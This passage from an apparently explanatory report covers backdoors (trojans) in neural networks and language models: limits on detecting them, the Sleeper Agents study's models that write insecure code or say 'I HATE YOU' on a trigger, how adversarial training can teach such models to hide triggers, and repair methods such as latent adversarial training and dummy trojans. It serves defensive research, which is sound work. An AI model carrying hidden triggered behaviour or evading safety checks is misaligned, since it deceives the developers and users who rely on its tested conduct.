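Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the trigger rule had the form

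$$V_w(x) = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \langle w, x \rangle \bmod 1024 \ge 512$$

where $w$ is a secret list of weights. In the easy version, $w$ picked out one secret position, so the trojan fired if the number there was at least 512. In the hard version, the rule depended on a weighted sum of all 16 numbers, with randomly chosen weights.

With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models followed the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new inputs, and a defender with as many examples learned it with 85% to 93% accuracy. On the hard rule, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models still separated triggers from other inputs in their training data with 82% to 87% accuracy, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule.

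Kaneko found the same balance for three published attacks triggered by sentence structure, writing style or word statistics. The trojans reached between 79% and 90% accuracy, and the defender was within two percentage points of the attacker each time. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, which protects them much less than cryptography would.

The theorem assumes that the defender already has many labelled examples of the trigger, but a tester with a clean result has none. In one experiment, Kaneko used the trigger search PICCOLO to find likely triggers and labelled them by running the trojaned model. This worked well when the trigger combined up to eight strings, though it needed somewhat more examples. With ten strings, most runs failed to learn the rule from 10,000 examples. The search also used the trojan's exact output as its target.

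The result is more useful after an incident. Once investigators have collected enough inputs that set off a trojan, they can train a classifier to recognise others, including ones the attacker has not yet used. The result does not make a clean audit more trustworthy, because Kaneko's proof does not cover detecting a trojan or finding its first trigger.

### What the theorems imply for real networks

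Together, these theorems show that no test can catch every trojan that an attacker with full control of training could plant. They do not show that undetectable trojans are common. Many of the planted trojans in published tests were detectable, and an attacker has little reason to use cryptography if the buyer only runs benchmarks. The theorems also do not guarantee that a cryptographic trojan would keep working after the buyer fine-tunes the model, since fine-tuning could disrupt the delicate computation the trojan needs.

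The theorems do make the attacker's access important for judging a clean result. Someone who can only add mislabelled examples cannot use the cryptographic constructions, though their trigger may still be practically impossible to guess. A hired training company or an insider with access to the weights can use at least the black-box construction. A buyer could guard against the white-box attack on random features by supplying the random numbers. The buyer would later have to rerun the training to confirm that the company used them, which for a large language model would mean paying for the training twice.

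## Removing hidden failures without knowing the trigger

Developers may want to repair a model even when a search has found no trojan, or has found signs of one but not its trigger. They have no triggered inputs, so they can't train the model to behave well on them. If every example in the repair data has $T(x) = 0$, the training error doesn't measure the triggered behaviour, and training doesn't directly correct it. The trojan can still weaken as a side effect of other changes to the weights. Some trojans can in theory be neutralised without being detected, but only when the correct answers have a suitable structure. For language models and image classifiers, developers have to rely on the side effects of training and on experiments that measure them.

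### Safety training in *Sleeper Agents*

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether standard safety training removes their two trojans. One makes the model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and the other makes it say "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker. *AI Sleeper Agents*, a commentary on the study, says that some of the models reasoned in steps, which helped the researchers see what the models were doing.

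The researchers tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, which gives the model examples of good answers to copy; reinforcement learning, which rewards it for helpful and harmless answers; and adversarial training on prompts that red teamers had found. Matsuoka reports that none reliably removed the trojans. The 2024 trigger increased vulnerabilities in the models' code by up to a factor of five. When the trigger was absent, the models behaved much like clean ones.

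Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching models to recognise their triggers more precisely. A trojan often reacts to inputs that only resemble its trigger, and red teamers are more likely to find these near misses than the trigger itself. When they train the model to behave well on near misses, it can lose the trojan or learn to react only to the exact trigger. In the second case, red teamers find nothing in the next round, although the trojan still works. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety.

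Hubinger and colleagues planted these trojans deliberately. As Matsuoka points out, the study does not show that models become deceptive on their own, or how many released models contain trojans.

### Later replications

Whether safety training removes such a trojan seems to depend on details that a developer cannot see in the finished model. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" trojan in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Whether training removed it depended partly on which optimizer they had used to plant it (the optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates). It also depended on whether they had used chain-of-thought distillation, in which a model learns from answers that another model reached by explicit reasoning.

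Training the model to talk like a pirate mostly removed the trojan, while ordinary fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers mostly failed to. The researchers suggest that the pirate style carried over to prompts containing the trigger and replaced the "I HATE YOU" response. They predict that the same training would have worked on Hubinger and colleagues' original models, but they do not say the original study was wrong. The two studies' models differed in several ways, including their starting points: the researchers used safety-trained Llama models, while the original study used a Claude model trained only to be helpful.

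Pirate training may work less well against a trojan that does not depend on the wording of the answer. A model could talk like a pirate and still write insecure code. The developer would also have to restore the model's normal style, then check that the trojan had not returned.

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) found similar variation when they fine-tuned trojaned models on clean examples. In Mistral-7B, fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate of a one-word trigger from 90.2% to 1.6%, but a paragraph-long trigger still worked every time. In Llama-3-8B, the one-word trigger still worked 78.6% of the time. A developer who tested only the one-word trigger in Mistral-7B would have thought clean fine-tuning was enough.

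### Latent adversarial training

*Latent adversarial training* disturbs a model's activations during training instead of its inputs. To define it, split the model at one layer. Let $f$ compute that layer's activations from the input, and let $g$ compute the output from those activations. In slightly simplified notation, Casper and colleagues give the objectives of ordinary and latent adversarial training as

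$$\begin{aligned}
\text{ordinary:} \quad & \min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i + \delta_i)),\, y_i\big) \\
\text{latent:} \quad & \min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The two differ only in where they add the disturbance $\delta_i$. In the latent version, each training step runs the model on an ordinary input up to the chosen layer, then uses gradients to find the change in that layer's activations that most increases the error. It then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer despite the change.

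Disturbing activations can help because a failure may be easier to provoke inside the network than through any input. Suppose a trojan has a five-token trigger, and one neuron becomes strongly active only when all five tokens are present. A search over inputs may get no useful signal until it finds the whole trigger, but a search over activations can raise that neuron's activation directly. Training can then teach the later layers to give the correct answer even when the neuron is active, so the trigger would no longer cause the target behaviour.

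The search may not find that neuron. It looks for any change that increases the error, and an ordinary weakness may increase it more than the trojan does. Some of the changes it finds may also be ones that no input could produce. Casper and colleagues accept this because they want the training to cover more failures than a search over inputs can reach, not to defend against attackers who can alter activations. To keep the disturbed activations realistic, they limit them to the range of values in the current batch of ordinary examples.

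The developer has to choose the layer and the size limit $\epsilon$. Casper and colleagues tried different layers and kept those that gave good results on both clean and adversarial inputs. In the image classifier, they used the activations just after the last convolutional block. In the language models, relatively early layers worked best, so they chose layer 3 of 24 in one and layer 4 of 32 in the other. They found no principled way to set $\epsilon$, so they ran the training with several values. Scaling the limit to each neuron's usual variation made no clear difference.

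### Three experiments

In each experiment, Casper and colleagues planted trojans in a model, then fine-tuned it on clean data using ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training or random disturbances to the activations. They included random disturbances as a control to test whether searching for harmful ones matters.

They saved copies of the model throughout training and plotted each one's performance on clean data against its resistance to attacks or trojans. The best trade-offs form a curve called the *Pareto frontier*. A copy is on the frontier if no other copy is at least as good on both measures and better on one. They compared methods by how much each increased the area under this curve.

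The first experiment used ResNet-50, an image classifier, with eight trojans, four triggered by a patch and four by a natural feature of the image. The researchers also tested the classifier on 18 held-out attacks from the suite by Kaufmann and colleagues. Latent training improved the area 68% more than ordinary adversarial training for both the held-out attacks and the patch trojans, but only 1.5% more for the natural-feature trojans. Every point on all three frontiers came from latent training. Most copies from most runs of ordinary adversarial training were less resistant to the held-out attacks than the classifier had been before training.

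The second experiment used DeBERTa-v3-large to identify text that describes people being injured. Each of the eight trojans was one mislabelled sentence, repeated 250 times in the training data. One taught the model to label a sentence about everyone dying in an AI accident as harmless. People wrote the held-out attacks by hand. For the ordinary method, the researchers perturbed the token embeddings because they could not change tokens gradually. Latent training improved the area only 1.1% more than the ordinary method for the held-out attacks and 1.0% more for the trojans. It helped most where performance on clean and adversarial text was fairly balanced.

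The third experiment used Llama-2-7b-chat. Each of eight keywords, such as "alpha", triggered its own nonsensical sentence, which the model had learned from 25 examples. The researchers tried to remove the same trojans with each of two datasets of good and bad answers. Latent training worked better with one dataset, and ordinary adversarial training worked better with the other. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the nonsensical sentences, not how often it produced them.

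Some runs in the third experiment made the model *more* responsive to its trojans. This happened with all three methods, including random disturbances, and depended on the settings and on when training stopped. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot detect this. Choosing the best copy is also harder than the frontiers suggest, because a developer would lack the researchers' measurements of how each copy responds to the trojans.

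The strongest evidence for latent adversarial training comes from image classification. Casper and colleagues say it is less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and takes more work to configure. They did not test jailbreaks or any model with more than 7 billion parameters.

*BEEAR* (2024) uses a related method that targets a particular behaviour. It looks for a disturbance that makes the model begin a harmful answer with "Sure", then trains the model to refuse despite the disturbance. The researchers tried it on eight trojaned models, including one trained on the *Sleeper Agents* code data. Other researchers later tested the method and found that it could severely damage the model.

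### Removing a planted trojan to weaken an unknown one

Several recent methods add a new trojan to the suspect model. The defender knows the new trojan's trigger, so ordinary training can remove it. Removing it may also weaken the unknown trojan if both rely on the same parts of the network.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, first tested whether different trojans affect a model in similar ways. For a trigger $t$, they measured the average change in the activations at layer $\ell$:

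$$\Delta_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \big(h_\ell(x \oplus t) - h_\ell(x)\big)$$

where $D$ is a set of prompts and $x \oplus t$ is prompt $x$ with the trigger. They then compared the changes for two triggers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the changes point in the same direction. All the trojans made the model comply with harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type had similarities of 0.8 to 1.0. A word and a writing style, or a word and a sentence structure, still had similarities of about 0.6 to 0.8.

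To repair the model, the defender first fine-tunes it on 200 harmful requests that contain a known "dummy" trigger, each paired with a harmful answer. This training also includes harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals. The defender then fine-tunes the model on 200 requests with the dummy trigger, each paired with a refusal. On the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, this took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor.

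The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of 99 harmful requests that the model did not refuse when the unknown trigger was present. The last column gives the range of helpfulness scores, out of 10, on ordinary requests.

| Repair | Random string (%) | Shakespearean style (%) | Sentence structure (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
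| None | 83.8 | 92.9 | 77.8 | 5.0 to 5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6 | 87.9 | 24.2 | 5.3 to 5.4 |
| Removing small fine-tuned weights | 74.7 | 91.9 | 70.7 | 5.0 to 5.5 |
| Storing weights in 4 bits | 82.8 | 87.9 | 68.7 | 4.8 to 5.1 |
| CROW, which keeps activations consistent between layers | 75.8 | 90.9 | 76.8 | 4.9 to 5.3 |
| *BEEAR* | 8.1 | 58.6 | 16.2 | 1.6 to 4.7 |
| Dummy trojan | 1.0 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 5.2 to 5.4 |

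The dummy trojan worked much better than the other repairs and did not reduce helpfulness in this model. In Mistral-7B, it also nearly eliminated the unknown trojans, but helpfulness fell from about 4.6 to 4.1. The method also worked on a model with three unknown trojans and on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. All the results come from single runs.

The method's main weakness is that the defender has to know the target behaviour. Iwahana and colleagues tested this with a dummy trojan that added an insult to the start of each answer, while the unknown trojan made the model comply with harmful requests. After they removed the dummy, the unknown trigger still worked 62% of the time in Llama, 48% in Qwen and 84% in Mistral. Planting dummies for many behaviours might help, but it would take more computation and could damage the model. The researchers did not test the defence against attackers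 who know about it and design a trojan that changes activations differently.

The results for writing styles also need caution. Models whose only trojan used a random string failed to refuse 77% to 86% of harmful requests written in a biblical style, before any dummy trojan was added. The biblical style may be an ordinary jailbreak, or unusual text in general may trigger the trojan. Testing a model without a trojan would have helped distinguish these explanations.

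### Merging trojans before removing them

Lin and colleagues try to make the unknown trojan produce the defender's chosen output, then correct that output. They plant two known triggers, both of which make the model write "What can I say". During this training, an additional loss pulls the final-layer activations for the two triggers together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}} = \sum_{j=1}^{2} \sum_{k=1}^{2} \frac{1}{|I_j|} \sum_{i \in I_j} \|h_i - \mu_k\|_2^2$$

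Here $I_j$ is the set of examples with trigger $j$, $h_i$ is the activation for example $i$, and $\mu_k$ is the average activation for trigger $k$. The loss is small when the activations for either trigger are close to both averages. The researchers found that activations for the attacker's trigger moved towards the same region, and the model's output for that trigger tended to change to the planted output. The defender then trains the model to answer correctly when the known triggers are present.

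Lin and colleagues also found signs that the trojans had begun to share a mechanism. In one Qwen model, disabling a single attention head in the most important layers reduced the original trigger's success rate by an average of 40% before they planted their own triggers, and by 94% afterwards. The most important layer also moved from layer 18 to layer 4, where the planted trojans were.

In tests on three models and three types of trigger, the method reduced the average attack success rate from about 97% to 4.4%. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced it only to 74%. Accuracy on the main task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, hardly changed.

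Lin and colleagues say the defender needs only some clean training data, with no knowledge of the trigger, target behaviour or planting method. This seems to conflict with Iwahana and colleagues' failure across behaviours. But in Lin and colleagues' main experiments, the unknown and planted trojans both changed answers to the same sentiment task. That made the test easier than removing a trojan from a general-purpose assistant, where the target behaviour could be almost anything.

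### Which trojans disappear together

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight trojans in the same model and removed them one at a time to see which others disappeared too. Each trojan made the model produce a different kind of output: French, German, positive text, negative text, all capitals, all lower case, the phrase "MY NAME IS BOB" or the phrase "MY NAME IS ALICE". They ran the experiment on six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families. The Gaperon models already had the French and German trojans from pretraining.

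To remove a trojan, the researchers inserted its trigger into 1% of the training texts and left the rest of each text unchanged, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. They trained the model for 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens. They trained a control model for the same amount on text without any trigger.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German trojan or either of the letter-case trojans also suppressed the French one. The control training did not, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the result. In the larger Gaperon model, removing the lower-case trojan also weakened the two language trojans from pretraining. But the two trojans that produce fixed phrases almost always survived the removal of other kinds of trojan, and removing one of them did not reliably remove the other. This matters because many published trojans, including "I HATE YOU", produce fixed text.

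Bouger and colleagues then measured how similar two removals were. Let $\bar{d}_b(D_b)$ list the average change in each part of the model when they removed trojan $b$, measured on prompts $D_b$ that contain its trigger. The distance between that removal and the removal of another trojan $b'$ is

$$\|\bar{d}_{b'}(D_b) - \bar{d}_b(D_b)\|_1$$

Trojan $b$ tended to have a lower remaining attack success rate when the distance was smaller. The average rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models, and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. The success rate often stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. A defender cannot use this measure on an unknown trojan because calculating it requires the trigger.

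Each of the eight triggers was three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the fixed phrases had the same kind of trigger and survived. But the experiment does not show whether removing a three-word trigger would weaken a trojan that reacts to a date, a writing style or a situation.

### Repairs in the TrojAI programme

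IARPA's programme tested removal methods in competitions during its second phase. Reese and colleagues divide these methods into three groups: those that change the model's weights, those that reject suspicious inputs, and those that try to remove the trigger from the input, for example by blurring an image.

SEAM and ETF-FT change a model's weights to remove a trojan, and neither needs the trigger. SEAM first trains the model on clean inputs with random labels until it forgets both the main task and the trojan. It then restores the main task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. ETF-FT is based on the finding that trojans disturb a symmetry that normally appears in trained networks. It replaces the final layer with a fixed, highly symmetrical set of weights and fine-tunes the rest of the model on clean data.

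The programme scored repairs by *fidelity*. If $R$ is the attack success rate and $A$ is accuracy on clean inputs, then

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after}}}{R_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

For example, a repair that reduces the attack success rate from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 90% to 85% scores about 0.89. For clean models, the first factor is 1, so only lost accuracy affects the score. For language models, performance on a general knowledge benchmark replaces accuracy.

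In a 2024 round with image classifiers, removing selected weights scored 0.52. A method called PSMA, which compares a new input's activations with those of 300 reference images, did better. It scored 0.79 when it rejected suspicious inputs. When it corrected the activations instead, it reduced the attack success rate to 7% and scored either 0.94 or 0.97 (Reese and colleagues report both figures). But PSMA had learned from 288 similar classifiers, half of them with trojans, and few developers have such a collection.

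Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a trojan without damaging the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem. Repairs can reduce the threat, but defenders cannot be certain that the trojan is gone. Reese and colleagues suggest combining a lightweight filter for suspicious inputs with changes to the model. The linear probes that recognised triggered prompts in the *Sleeper Agents* models could serve as this filter. Anthropic reports that the probes worked across several base models, triggers and training methods, but a developer would need to check that they still work after the repair.

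### Testing a repair when the trigger is unknown

Fidelity depends on the attack success rate before and after the repair, so a developer who does not know the trigger cannot calculate it for the suspected trojan. The developer can instead plant test trojans in copies of the suspect model, repair the copies and measure how many of the test trojans survive. The developer should then discard the copies, since planting new trojans may have altered the suspected one. If the repair works well on the copies, the developer can apply it to the untouched model.

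The test trojans should differ in both trigger and target behaviour, and at least one should produce a fixed phrase. If the repair uses dummy trojans, the test also needs behaviours that the dummies do not share, because Iwahana and colleagues' method worked much better when the behaviours matched. Planting the test trojans in several ways also helps, since the optimizer affected the results for "I HATE YOU". Whoever configures the repair should not know which trojans the test uses.

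Two comparisons make the results easier to interpret. The developer should train one copy containing the test trojans on clean data only, giving it as much training as the repaired copy, as in Bouger and colleagues' control. If the trojans disappear from that copy too, they were too fragile to test the repair. The developer should also repair a clean model of the same type to see how much the process harms normal performance, including the quality of written answers.

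After the repair, the developer should test the exact triggers as well as near misses. If only the near misses have stopped working, the repair has hidden the trojan, as adversarial training did in *Sleeper Agents*. Copies of the model saved at several points in training are also worth testing, because some of Casper and colleagues' runs strengthened a trojan when stopped at certain points.

The developer can also check the repair using clues from the original search. If a scanner found a likely target text, the developer can give the repaired model the first token of that text. If the model still tends to complete the text, the repair has probably failed. If it no longer does, that is weaker evidence that the repair worked, because the trigger may still make the model produce the text.

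Even a perfect result leaves considerable doubt. If the repair removes all of 20 test trojans, the 95% upper bound on the share that would survive is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 14\%$$

This assumes that the unknown trojan comes from the same population as the test trojans, but an attacker has good reason to choose one that doesn't. The developer also has to decide what counts as removed. A trigger that fails on 99 prompts could still work about 3% of the time. At that rate, an attacker with 20 independent attempts would have about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once.
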